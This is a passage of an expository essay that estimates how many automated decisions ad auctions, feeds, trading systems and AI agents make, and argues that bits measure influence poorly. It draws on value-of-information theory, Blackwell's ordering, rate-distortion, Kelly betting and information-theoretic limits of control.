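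In this example the site uses five exchanges, each exchange contacts 30 platforms, and each platform scores 100 ads. A third of the platforms bid.

| What is counted | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ads scored | 5 × 30 × 100 | 15,000 |
| Choices whether to bid | 5 × 30 | 150 |
| Bids | A third of 150 | 50 |
| Exchange auctions | One per exchange | 5 |
| Ads shown | Best of the five winners | 1 |

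Someone could call any of these the number of decisions. If the site adds a sixth exchange, the first four counts rise by a fifth, but the reader still sees one ad. Engineering changes can also alter the counts. In March 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, described replacing ad models that processed every pairing of a person and an ad separately. The new model processes the person once per request and uses the result for all the candidate ads. Counts of inner steps also tend to grow when computing gets cheaper. PubMatic's impressions rose by 28% in 2025 while its cost per impression fell by 20%.

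### A counting rule

A more stable count includes only a machine's final selections, those that take effect on a person or organization before any later step can discard them. The page view then counts as one decision, and the 15,000 scores, 150 choices, 50 bids and five auctions are listed separately as inner counts.

Under this rule, a program that refuses loan applications makes a decision each time it refuses one, but a program that only passes a score to a loan officer makes none, because the officer can overrule the score. If the officer follows the score every time, the rule probably overstates the officer's part in the decisions.

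The rule also requires naming the effect. A losing bid has no effect on what the reader sees, but every platform that receives the reader's location can keep it. A study of privacy should therefore count the 150 deliveries of data, and a study of what people see should count the one ad.

### Advertising

The best-known estimate of advertising volume counts broadcasts of personal data in online ad auctions. In *The Biggest Data Breach* (2022), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, estimated that these auctions broadcast Americans' data 294 billion times a day and Europeans' 197 billion times. The annual totals are 107 trillion and 71 trillion, or 178 trillion together. The estimates come from 30 days of industry figures whose source is confidential, so outsiders cannot check them. ICCL considers them low because they leave out Facebook and Amazon.

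An older set of figures gives a similar order of magnitude. In about 2019, the browser company Brave collected estimates for five exchanges that add up to 545 billion bid requests a day. This total is worldwide but excludes Google. Brave calculated two of the five figures from a ratio published by one exchange.

A broadcast invites bids, an auction picks a winner, and a sale happens when the winner's ad appears and the advertiser pays. Geoghegan reports 178 trillion auctions, but ICCL counted broadcasts, and one auction can involve more than one broadcast. The largest American broadcaster in ICCL's data, BidSwitch, relays requests between exchanges and buyers, so the same request may appear twice in the data.

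Ad sales are much rarer than broadcasts. In 2017 the exchange AppNexus ran 123 billion auctions to sell 10.7 billion ads, a ratio of about 11.5 to 1. If that ratio held for all 107 trillion American broadcasts a year, they would have led to about 9 trillion ads, or 77 per person per day. That number is believable, but the ratio is old and comes from one company.

More recent figures are higher, but they are all inner counts. In ICCL's data, PubMatic accounts for 13% of broadcasts, or about 23 trillion a year. PubMatic's own figure for 2025 is nearly 15 times as high. Four years of growth at 28% a year would less than triple the volume, so the two figures probably measure different things. PubMatic's *Form 10-K* also mentions a trillion bids a day, only about one for each impression it processes.

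The Trade Desk's platform for ad buyers evaluates 20 million ad opportunities every second, or about 630 trillion a year, according to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026). This figure shouldn't be added to PubMatic's 337 trillion, because PubMatic works for sellers and both companies may count the same space on the same page.

### Content ranking

In April 2026 Meta reported that its systems handle trillions of inference requests a day. An inference request is a call for a trained model to process one input, and a single ad request may pass through several families of models. In August Meta wrote that ad recommendation systems must find and rank thousands of ads within milliseconds, processing millions of candidates a second.

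These figures can't be combined into a single count. Even 10 million candidates a second would make only 864 billion a day, fewer than the inference requests, probably because the candidates are all ads while the requests also cover other kinds of content. The closest figure to a final count is Meta's statement that it serves "billions of AI-powered experiences" a day, which include both recommendations and replies from its AI assistant.

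In 2023, the social network X, then called Twitter, published more precise figures for one feed, along with much of its ranking code. For each request, the system selected about 1,500 posts from hundreds of millions. A model then predicted how likely the user was to like each post, reply to it or react in other ways, and combined these predictions into a score. The system ran about 5 billion times a day, so it scored posts roughly 7.5 trillion times a day. X has since changed its ranking model, and the volumes may have changed too.

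Counting the items that appear on a screen fits the rule better than counting feeds, because people stop scrolling before they reach the end of a feed. If 240 million American adults each spent an hour a day on feeds and saw a new item every ten seconds, they would see about 3 × 10¹³ items a year. The hour and the ten seconds are both guesses, though an hour is well below the 4.6 hours of daily screen time that the screenshot study found.

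### Trading

American markets keep the most complete records. Brokers and exchanges must report each event in the life of an order for shares or options to a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. (An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price.) The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) reports 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024, or about 611 billion per trading day in 2024. The plan approved in 2016 anticipated about 15 trillion records a year.

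One order can create several events, as a broker receives it, sends it to an exchange, changes it, and then cancels it or completes a trade. Options also generated 8.8 billion price quotes on the median day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion on the median day in March 2025. A firm that offers thousands of options on a company's shares may have to update all of its quotes when the share price moves. A formula can calculate the new quotes, so thousands of them may contain little information beyond the price change that caused them.

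Trades are far fewer. Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* (2026), from a brokerage firm, reports that US stock markets traded an average of 16.38 billion shares a day in August 2026, worth $933.52 billion. If the average trade was 150 shares, which is a guess, there were about 110 million trades a day, or 28 billion a year.

The number of orders lies in between. In the Canadian data that Brogaard and colleagues studied, about one limit order in 20 led to a trade. At that rate, 28 billion trades would mean about 550 billion limit orders. The ratio varies by type of security. The SEC's *Summary Metrics by Decile and Quartile* (2026) gives cancellations per trade separately for ordinary shares and exchange-traded products, grouped by size, price, volatility and turnover.

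Trades are the clearest final selections because they change who owns something. But offers that nobody accepts can also move prices, so someone interested in prices should count limit orders, which gives a total about 20 times as high. Counting audit trail events instead would multiply the total by more than 5,000, though many of those events concern options.

### AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task in many steps. Meta uses an agent called KernelEvolve to write kernels, the small programs that tell a chip how to perform a model's operations. An engineer specifies the operation, the chip and the performance goal. The agent looks up the chip's documentation, writes candidate kernels, tests them for accuracy and speed, and uses the results to write better ones. After trying hundreds of alternatives, it outputs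 the best.

The counting rule treats this whole search as at most one decision, made when the kernel goes into use. The candidates belong to a separate, inner count. Choosing one of 500 candidates takes about 9 bits, but the choice can affect a lot of later work. KernelEvolve made one ad model on Nvidia chips process over 60% more requests in the same time, and its kernels run in systems that handle trillions of requests a day.

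Companies usually report the volume of AI work in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. In October 2025 Google said it was processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across its products, and the industry's volume has surely grown since then.

Tokens are a poor measure of decisions, partly because totals of tokens processed include what the model reads as well as what it writes. Suppose an agent books a flight in 50 steps, each of which adds 1,000 tokens to its record of the task, and it rereads the whole record at every step. It processes 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 50,000 tokens, or about 1.3 million, to make one booking, although the final record is only 50,000 tokens long. Also, a model that reasons for 2,000 tokens before answering "yes" makes the same decision as one that answers "yes" immediately.

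At the example's rate of about 25,000 tokens per step, Google's monthly total would be enough for roughly 50 billion steps. Much of that total came from uses other than agents, and many agent steps only read a file or run a test, so the number of final selections must be much lower.

Evidence on human approval is better. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of nearly a million tool calls, the requests an agent makes to use a tool. It estimated that 73% had some human involvement and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as emails to customers. A language model classified the calls from the records and may have labelled some as having human involvement when they had none. The study also found that new users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

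Approval does not always involve much choice. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. If an observer knows only that rate, each answer carries about 0.37 bits. The percentage alone does not show whether users approve so often because the requests are reasonable or because they have stopped reading them.

### Bits and money per decision

Decisions convert into bits in the same way as votes. If 1,024 ads are suitable for a reader, choosing one takes at most 10 bits. But suppose that half the time the winner is one of eight ads for things the reader recently looked at, and otherwise it is one of about 1,000 others. The entropy is then

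1 + ½ × 3 + ½ × 10 = 7.5 bits

The first bit records which group the ad came from, and the other terms record which ad it was.

Many decisions inside these systems carry much less information. If a program bids on one opportunity in 100, each choice of whether to bid has an entropy of 0.08 bits. If a trading program cancels 95% of its limit orders, the outcome of each order, cancelled or traded, has an entropy of 0.29 bits.

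By the same method, choosing one of 1,500 posts in a feed takes up to 10.6 bits. If half the posts shown are among 32 recent ones from a user's favourite accounts, the entropy is about 9 bits. Choosing whether to buy or sell shares, at one of eight prices and in one of eight sizes, takes up to 7 bits.

| US, one year | Final selections | Inner count | Bits per selection | Money per selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
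| Auctioned ads | 9 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ broadcasts | 7.5 | About 1 cent |
| Items in feeds | 3 × 10¹³ | Perhaps 1,000 times as many posts scored | 9 | No price |
| Share trades | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ events, including options | Up to 7 | About $8,600 traded |
| AI agents' actions | No reliable total | Tokens, candidates and tool calls | Varies with the task | Varies with the task |

The first three rows add up to about 4 × 10¹³ decisions and 3.5 × 10¹⁴ bits a year. Feeds account for most of both, so the totals depend heavily on guesses about how long and how fast people scroll. The total in bits is an upper bound, because feeds often show the same popular post to millions of people. Somebody who already had a ranking program and all its inputs would learn almost nothing from its selections.

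The price of an ad is $91 billion, ICCL's figure for American spending on automated advertising in 2021, divided by 9 trillion ads. This price may be too high, since some of that money probably went to platforms whose broadcasts ICCL did not count. The value of a trade is larger than the amount that depends on the program's choice. For example, if a better choice would have saved a cent a share, the amount that depends on the choice in a 150-share trade is $1.50.

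The stakes in inner decisions are tiny. The Trade Desk's revenue in 2025 was $2.9 billion, or about $4.60 for every million ad opportunities it evaluated (The Trade Desk 2026). PubMatic's revenue was about $280 million, or 83 cents per million impressions. A program that refuses someone a loan or a benefit may change that person's life, but adding every such refusal in the country would barely increase the total number of decisions.

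## Why are bits not a measure of influence?

Choosing an ad for someone can carry 7.5 bits, while approving or refusing their loan carries at most one, though the loan matters far more to them. This mismatch arises because Shannon left meaning out of his theory. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* to Shannon's book, Weaver imagines a sender with only two possible messages, the full text of the King James Bible and the word "yes". If the two are equally likely, choosing either one conveys one bit.

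Suppose a government plans a war that the legislature can veto. The threat behind the plan is equally likely to be real or imaginary. War would save a net 20,000 lives if the threat is real and lose a net 10,000 if it is imaginary. The legislature knows which is true and will veto the war only if the threat is imaginary, so its answer carries one bit. Meanwhile, a million people click "like" or "dislike" on posts about the war. If their clicks are independent and evenly split, they carry a million bits, but the government ignores them.

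Without the legislature, the government would go to war, because that saves 5,000 lives on average. With the legislature's veto, it goes to war only when the threat is real, which saves 10,000 lives on average. One bit from the legislature therefore saves 5,000 more lives on average, while a million bits of clicks save none.

A legislature can also have a great deal of influence but negative value. If it tossed a coin, it would block the war just as often, but the average saving would fall to 2,500 lives, half of what the government would achieve alone.

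### The value of information

The decision analyst Ronald Howard set out the general method behind this calculation in 1966. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after a message arrives instead of before:

value = E[max over a of E(u | message)] − max over a of E(u)

Here a is an action, u is how good the result is, and E is the average over everything that might happen. In the war example, the first term is 10,000 lives and the second is 5,000. The value can't be negative for someone who understands the message and can ignore it, but the government could not ignore the coin.

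Washburn's *Bits, Bangs, or Bucks* describes a military study that used this method to value a weather forecast. Planners scored air attacks by the value of the targets destroyed minus the value of the aircraft lost. The best plan without a forecast scored 119.4 on average. Choosing a plan after seeing the forecast raised the average to 139.7, so the forecast was worth 20.3 points.

Washburn also imagines a commander deciding whether to fire at a tank that has a 90% chance of belonging to the enemy. Learning whose tank it is provides 0.47 bits, while learning whether its serial number is odd or even provides a full bit but doesn't help the commander decide. Information also has no value to someone who can't act on it, and an American general worried that better-informed soldiers might "just die smarter". Washburn doubts that anyone will find a measure of power as general as entropy is for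 uncertainty, because what a person can change depends so much on the situation.

### Two alarms that change places

A source with fewer bits can be more useful even when both sources concern the same question. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give an abstract example that fits a town with one repair crew. In a typical eight days, a water pipe bursts in the north on three days and in the south on two, and nothing happens on the other three. Each morning the town sends the crew north or south, and can choose one of two alarms to guide it:

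- The south alarm rings whenever a southern pipe bursts, but also on a third of all other days.
- The general alarm rings for every southern burst and two-thirds of northern ones. It never rings when nothing has burst.

With the south alarm, the town sends the crew south when the alarm rings and north when it is silent, and the crew repairs four pipes in eight days. The general alarm is better at detecting trouble but doesn't show where the trouble is. When it rings, the trouble is equally likely to be in the north or the south, so the crew repairs only three pipes, the same number as if it went north every day.

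Now suppose the crew can find the burst by itself, and the town only has to decide whether to call the crew in. The general alarm leads to the right decision on seven days out of eight, and the south alarm on five, which is no better than calling the crew in every day.

| Source | Bits a day | Pipes repaired in 8 days | Days with the right call-in decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0 | 3 | 5 |
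| South alarm | 0.31 | 4 | 5 |
| General alarm | 0.66 | 3 | 7 |

The number of bits is the same for both decisions, but which alarm is more valuable depends on the decision. To compare the alarms by value, the town must first agree on what it is deciding and what counts as a good result. In politics, people often disagree about these things. For instance, the veto would have a different value to a government that counted only its own citizens' lives.

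The statistician David Blackwell worked out when such agreement is unnecessary. One source is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, whatever they want, if and only if the second is a garbled version of the first. This means that someone could produce the second source's messages from the first's alone, by merging them or altering them at random. In symbols,

K₂ = G × K₁

K₁ and K₂ are tables giving the probability of each message in each state of the world. G is a table of garbling probabilities, which are the same in every state.

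Suppose an inspector is right about a bridge 90% of the time, and a newspaper reverses one in ten of the inspector's verdicts at random. The newspaper is then right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, so anyone who can read the inspector's report has no reason to prefer the newspaper. The clerk who recorded each form only as "library" or "something else" garbled the forms in the same way.

If one source is better for everyone than another, it also carries at least as many bits, by the data processing inequality. But the alarms show that a source can carry more bits without being better for everyone. Few pairs of political channels are likely to pass Blackwell's test, because a petition or a letter usually contains something that nobody could work out from the election results.

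### Choosing which errors matter

Rate-distortion theory, also due to Shannon, gives the fewest bits that keep errors below a chosen level. Distortion here means the errors in a copy of a message, not the loss of welfare caused by a voting rule. For a series of independent yes-or-no answers, the minimum number of bits per answer is

R(D) = H(p) − H(D)

where p is the share of people who answer yes, D is the share of errors the receiver will accept, and H(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probabilities x and 1 − x. The formula applies when D is no larger than p or 1 − p.

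Suppose 1,000 residents divide evenly on a question, and the council wants a record of who said what but can accept mistakes in 25% of the answers. Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, calculates the minimum as 0.189 bits per answer, or 189 bits for all 1,000. The council could simply store one answer from each pair of residents and assume that the other resident agreed. Half of the assumed answers would be wrong, which meets the 25% limit, but the record would take 500 bits. Getting close to 189 requires encoding many answers together. If the council accepted mistakes in only 10% of the answers, it would need at least 531 bits.

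This comes closer to measuring useful bits, but only because someone has defined what counts as an error. The formula treats mistakes about all residents as equally bad. If the council only needs to know which side won, one bit is enough. *On the Structure of Information* (2024) generalizes this idea by defining information as the reduction in expected loss, so the amount of information depends on which losses the analyst chooses to count.

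### A case where bits equal gains

In one well-known situation, more bits always mean a proportionate gain. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler who learns baseball results over a private wire while he can still place bets. The teams are evenly matched and each bet pays even money. If the wire is always right, it carries one bit per game, and the gambler doubles his money with every game by staking everything.

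If the wire is sometimes wrong, a gambler who stakes everything will eventually lose it all. To make his money grow fastest in the long run, he should stake a fraction q − p of it, where q is the chance that the wire is right and p the chance that it is wrong. The number of doublings per game is then

G = 1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q

A gambler whose wire is wrong 10% of the time stakes 80% of his money on each game. Nine wins and one loss turn $100 into about $3,970, which is 5.3 doublings in ten games, or 0.53 per game. That is exactly the mutual information, in bits per game, between the wire's report and the result.

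The growth of a gambler's money matches the information he receives only if he can reinvest his winnings and vary his stakes. Kelly also considers a gambler whose wife lets him bet only one dollar a week, which he puts on the team the wire names. If the wire's error rate rises from 10% to 25%, his average profit falls from 80 cents a week to 50, a drop of 38%, while the information falls by 64%.

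*Spurious Information in Large Markets* (2026) finds a similar match between information and value for investors. In a standard model where payoffs follow a bell curve, the most an investor would pay for a signal is its mutual information divided by the investor's risk aversion. A bit is therefore worth twice as much to an investor who is half as risk-averse, so even in this model the number of bits alone doesn't determine the price.

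Financial markets somewhat resemble Kelly's game, because a trader who is often right has more money to trade with next time. Elections don't, because a voter who judged the last government correctly still has only one vote, like the gambler who can bet only a dollar a week.

### Bits that a system needs to survive

All of these methods except Blackwell's require somebody to say what is good for the decision-maker. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, try to avoid this by asking which information a system needs to keep itself in existence. They call this semantic information. Their test scrambles part of what the system knows about its surroundings and checks whether it survives less well. The semantic information is the least that can remain without any change in survival:

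S = min I(X; φ(Y)), with viability unchanged

X is the state of the system, Y is the state of its surroundings, and φ merges states of the surroundings that the system no longer tells apart. Viability measures how well the system maintains itself. An animal that knows which of two places has food, plus 1,000 bits of trivia, has 1,001 bits of information, of which one is semantic.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated an agent standing at the middle of five locations in a row, one of which contains food. The agent knows which one, so it has log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information. But it can reach food in the middle three locations immediately, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the far left, the far right or somewhere between. With probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, that takes 1.37 bits. The other 0.95 bits make no difference to its survival.

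They acknowledge that the scientist still chooses the measure of viability, though they think nearly any other goal requires survival. In politics, survival is a poor substitute for those other goals. If a dictatorship needed its secret police files to stay in power, the files would count as semantic information, but the wishes of people it could safely ignore would not.

### How a ballot steers decisions it never mentions

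A channel that carries few bits can affect many decisions if people act on what they expect it to carry. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. A restaurant owner who expects customers to leave after one bad meal keeps the kitchen clean without waiting for a complaint. A manufacturer may drop a design it expects buyers to hate, and no sales record will show that buyers had any effect.

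In elections, the mechanism relies on retrospective voting, in which voters judge politicians by what they did in office. Suppose a contractor offers a mayor a favour worth $5,000 to skip a safety inspection. The cost she expects from accepting is

chance that voters notice × fall in her chance of re-election if they do × value of another term

If she puts these at 10%, 20 percentage points and $400,000, the cost is $8,000 and she refuses. She can reason this way about every decision. If she always behaves well and always wins, the election result is certain and its entropy is zero, even though the possibility of losing influenced everything she did.

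*Chronicle of an election foretold* (Soontjens, 2021) gives evidence that politicians think this way. Of 321 Belgian politicians interviewed in 2018, 251 said they preferred to follow their own convictions rather than voters' wishes. Yet nearly all of them said they cared about public opinion. One member of parliament called considering it "a constant reflex", because she needed votes to win the seats required to carry out her ideas.

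How much an election restrains politicians depends on how much attention they think voters pay. If the mayor put the chance of being noticed at 5%, her expected cost would be $4,000 and she would accept the favour. Soontjens finds that politicians overestimate how much citizens know about what happens in parliament. An election may therefore restrain them more than voters' actual attention warrants, at least until they learn how few voters pay attention.

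### Where anticipation fails

A retiring politician has no re-election to lose, and one who breaks a promise early in a term may not face voters for several years. Voters also make systematic mistakes when they judge a politician's record, according to research that Soontjens reviews. Studies have found mixed evidence that politicians follow public opinion more closely when an election is near or their seat is competitive. It is hard to settle this from records of behaviour alone, because a politician who gives in to voters makes the same decisions as one who agreed with them all along.

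Anticipation can also make decisions worse. If voters know less than a politician and can't observe a policy's results, the politician may choose what looks good to voters over what would work. Woon (2014), in *An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice*, tested this in a laboratory. Participants playing voters created an incentive to pander, though a weaker one than theory predicted, and those playing politicians didn't take advantage of it.

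Politicians can also avoid blame by leaving decisions to others. Foster (2021), in *Three Essays on Executive Action*, argues that members of Congress may willingly let the president decide a matter so that they avoid attacks from voters or interest groups. Voters have then influenced who decides, but not necessarily what the decision is.

How well a vote works also depends on the politician's aims. In the model in *Ideologues or Pragmatists* (Friedenberg, 2023), the politician understands policy and the voter does not. This ignorance doesn't hurt the voter if the politician wants the same policy in all circumstances. It hurts him if the politician's wishes vary with the circumstances, even when they are almost identical to the voter's. The voter may therefore do better with an ideologue than with a pragmatist who nearly agrees with him, although his ballot has the same capacity in both cases.

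### What a count of bits can rule out

The number of bits does not limit how much is at stake. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of a hamburger containing a million joules of energy, hidden in one of two places. A hungry system that has time to search only one place gains half a million joules on average from knowing where the hamburger is. The minimum energy physically required to acquire that one bit at room temperature is about 10²⁶ times smaller.

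But bits do limit how well a decision can fit the facts. The Soviet mathematician Ruslan Stratonovich made this precise by defining the value of an amount of information as the best result anyone could achieve with it. *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) gives the definition as

V(λ) = max E(u), with mutual information of at most λ

Rate-distortion theory gives the maximum accuracy possible with a given number of bits about the answer to a question. For a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, somebody with 0.189 bits can be right at most 75% of the time, and somebody with none can be right only half the time. A channel may fall far short of its limit, as the million clicks did.

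The limit is severe when there are many options. Suppose a town has 1,000 possible budgets, each equally likely to be the best, and the council knows nothing except the result of a yes-or-no referendum. It can plan one budget for "yes" and another for "no", so it will never choose the other 998. Its chance of choosing the best one is at most 2 in 1,000, however important the budget is and however carefully residents vote.

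Anticipation doesn't remove this limit. A mayor who fears losing the next election has a reason to choose the budget residents want, but she still has to learn which one that is from polls, letters, conversations or her own life in the town. The total information from these sources limits how well she can choose.

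## How many bits does keeping a system under control require?

A mayor who has chosen the right budget still has to keep to it while prices, tax receipts and the weather change. In engineering, control means holding something near a target despite disturbances. It takes a continuing supply of information, whereas choosing well once takes a fixed amount. Three theorems set minimums for that supply. They concern how many different responses a controller needs, how much it gains by observing before it acts, and how many bits a month it needs to stop errors from growing.

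### Enough responses for the disturbances

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), imagines a game for two players, one standing for the world's disturbances and the other for a regulator. The first picks a row of a table. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. Suppose no outcome appears twice in the same column, so the same response to two disturbances always leads to two different results. With r rows and c columns, at least r/c different outcomes will then occur, however well the regulator plays. In logarithms, this is the law of requisite variety:

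V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

The variety, V, is log₂ of the number of possibilities. A regulator can remove no more variety than it has. If a town's water supply can fail in eight ways, each with its own remedy, and the repair crew can carry out only two remedies, the town will see at least four different outcomes when it wanted one. The failures have 3 bits of variety and the crew's responses have 1, which leaves at least 2 bits in the outcomes.

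The regulator also has to find out which disturbance has occurred, so its capacity as a communication channel limits how well it can regulate. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each with a variety of a million bits a day in its manoeuvres. The general learns of these manoeuvres through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. Complete regulation is impossible because the general receives only 576,000 bits a day, while the manoeuvres have a variety of 10 million.

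Some disturbances die out without any response, as when thick walls keep a cold night from chilling a house. The full law subtracts a further term, K, for this buffering. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, a 2026 paper on AI agents, leaves the term out and requires a regulator to have at least as much variety as its environment. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that this popular version does not hold in general. A bacterium has only two actions, moving at random more often or less often, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. Comparing everything that can go wrong in a country with what voters can express would therefore exaggerate the shortage.

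Counting a regulator's available responses can also make it look better equipped than it is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that only what a system will do, not everything it can do, counts towards requisite variety. An agency with ten legal powers that always sends the same warning letter has an effective variety of zero bits.

### What a controller gains by looking first

An open-loop controller acts without observing the system, like a lamp on a timer. A closed-loop controller observes first and then chooses its action. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare the two by how much each can reduce the system's entropy. Their main theorem, in the form given in the longer *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, is

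ΔH(closed) ≤ max ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

ΔH is the reduction in entropy, X is the state of the system before the controller acts, and C is the state of the controller. The maximum covers every fixed action and every set of starting probabilities. Each bit the controller learns about the system therefore lets it reduce entropy by at most one bit more than the best control without feedback.

Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and somebody in another room wants it off. They can only press a button that switches it from one state to the other. Pressing it without knowing whether the lamp is on leaves them as uncertain as before, so open-loop control with this button removes no entropy. Learning whether the lamp is on gives them one bit of information, which lets them turn it off every time. If the report about the lamp is wrong 10% of the time, it provides 0.53 bits, and acting on it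 reduces the entropy of the lamp's state by the same amount. If they also had a button that always turns the lamp off, they would need no information about its state.

Feedback is therefore only one way to achieve control. Ashby contrasts a tortoise, whose shell stops most blows without its knowing about them, with a fencer who wears no armour and has to watch an opponent closely. Similarly, a sea wall protects a town without anyone having to forecast a flood, whereas an evacuation plan depends on a warning.

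Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control, but low entropy does not guarantee a good result. Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015) point out in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* that entropy does not distinguish one definite state from another. A lamp stuck on has an entropy of zero, as does a government that always does the opposite of what voters ask.

### How fast corrections must arrive

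The data-rate theorem applies to systems in which errors grow if nobody corrects them. In a linear system, a deviation can be broken into parts that each grow or shrink by a constant factor in every period. These factors are the system's eigenvalues, and those of size 1 or more count as unstable here. Braslavsky, Middleton and Freudenberg (2003), in *Feedback Stabilization over Signal-to-Noise Ratio Constrained Channels*, give the condition that Nair and Evans proved for a channel without errors or delay:

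R > Σ log₂|ηᵢ|, summed over the unstable eigenvalues ηᵢ

If the feedback rate R, in bits per period, is above a certain minimum, some scheme can bring the system back to its target. At or below that minimum, no scheme can do so reliably at a steady exponential pace. If one part of a deviation doubles every month, another grows by half and a third shrinks by a tenth, the minimum is 1 + 0.58 + 0, or about 1.58 bits a month. The shrinking part adds nothing because it corrects itself.

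Nair, Evans and colleagues, in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, explain the theorem by comparing how fast uncertainty grows with how fast messages reduce it. Suppose any deviation of a town's spending from its plan doubles every month. If the treasurer knows the deviation only to within a range $1,000 wide, the range will be $2,000 wide a month later. A one-bit message indicating whether the deviation is in the upper or lower half cuts the range back to $1,000, and the treasurer can then correct for its midpoint. With 1 bit a month, the uncertainty stays the same. Shrinking it takes more than 1 bit a month, or more than 48 bits over a four-year term.

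Gupta and Murray write in *Lecture Summary* that only the long-term average rate has to exceed the minimum. The scheme in Nair and colleagues' proof uses this by sending one message at the start of each block of time and nothing for the rest. Nair and colleagues don't recommend the scheme for practical use, and the table shows why.

| Time between messages | Bits each message must exceed | Growth of a deviation while waiting |
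|---|---|---|
| One month | 1 | 2 times |
| Three months | 3 | 8 times |
| One year | 12 | 4,096 times |
| Four years | 48 | 281 trillion times |

If a deviation doubles every month, a single message of just over 48 bits at the end of a four-year term meets the required average, but by then a deviation of $1 has grown to $281 trillion. Sending the message at the start would avoid this only if nothing new went wrong during the term. The ballots in a national election hold far more than 48 bits, but they all arrive at once, so they could not control such a deviation.

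New disturbances also make it unwise to run close to the minimum. Suppose fresh surprises move the town's spending by up to $500 in either direction each month. By Gupta and Murray's formula, the largest deviation that keeps recurring is at least

$500 ÷ (1 − 2^−(R − 1))

This is $1,000 at 2 bits a month, about $7,500 at 1.1 bits and about $72,000 at 1.01 bits. The spending is technically stable at all three rates, but a town could hardly say it was under control at 1.01 bits.

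Sahai and Mitter, in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity*, show that ordinary channel capacity is not enough to keep a system under control when messages can go wrong. Suppose the treasurer's monthly message carries 20 bits but gets lost half the time. The average is still 10 bits a month, ten times the minimum, yet the average deviation has no upper limit. A gap that lasts one month longer is half as likely but doubles the deviation, so long gaps add as much to the average deviation as short ones. Stabilization requires what Sahai and Mitter call anytime capacity, which also accounts for how reliably messages arrive. Franceschetti, in *The Complex Braid of Communication and Control*, ranks this requirement between Shannon's capacity, which allows rare errors, and zero-error capacity, which allows none.

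### Growth matters more than the number of decisions

Under the data-rate theorem, the information needed to keep a system stable depends on how fast its errors grow, not on how many decisions it makes. An advertising exchange that makes a billion choices a day needs no corrective information for stability if every mistake fades by itself. A single lending rule whose errors double every month needs more than 1 bit a month. A deviation that grows by 5% a year grows by 22% over a four-year term and needs only 0.28 bits in that time, so elections might be frequent enough to control it.

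Ashby similarly argues that very large systems are hard to regulate because of the variety of disturbances they face, which tends to increase with size, rather than because of size itself. Correcting the errors in 1,000 programs takes more than 1,000 bits a month if each has an independent error that doubles every month, but only slightly more than 1 bit a month if they run the same software and share a single such error. Ashby calls a pattern like this shared error a constraint, and thinks finding one may be the only way a regulator with fixed capacity can control a very large system.

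Automation can still raise the required rate by making errors grow faster. If an error in a trading program doubles every second, correcting it takes just over 1 bit a second, which is within a person's capacity of about 10 bits a second. If the error doubles every millisecond, correcting it takes more than 1,000 bits a second, which is beyond any person's capacity.

### Setting goals slowly and correcting errors quickly

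People can control such a fast system if they don't have to make every correction themselves. Ashby divides the work between a controller, who chooses the target, and a regulator, which counters the disturbances. If the regulator works perfectly, the controller gets whatever outcome they choose without needing to know what the disturbances were.

Ashby's example is a water bath whose temperature needs correcting 100 times a day. Each correction is a choice between warming and cooling, so a year of them takes 36,500 bits. If someone can instead build a thermostat with 1,000 bits of design choices, each of those bits replaces about 36 bits of correction over the year. The law of requisite variety still holds, because the thermostat gets information from other sources. It senses the water's temperature without the person's help, and the manufacturers of its parts have already made many of the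 design choices. Choosing one of 16 temperatures each morning then takes the person 4 bits, and the thermostat makes the day's 100 corrections.

The human body also combines fast and slow control. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) analyses a simplified model of movement in which vision is accurate but slow and reflexes are fast but inaccurate. The best arrangement in that model is to plan with vision and correct with reflexes. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures* (2019) reports a related experiment in which researchers varied the delay and accuracy of a steering wheel to imitate different kinds of nerves. They found that a suitable mix of slow but accurate components and fast but inaccurate ones can produce steering that is both fast and accurate.

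Governments use layers as well. In Britain, ministers set an inflation target, and the Bank of England changes interest rates to meet it. Ministers can change the target with a few bits, while the bank's staff follow thousands of prices.

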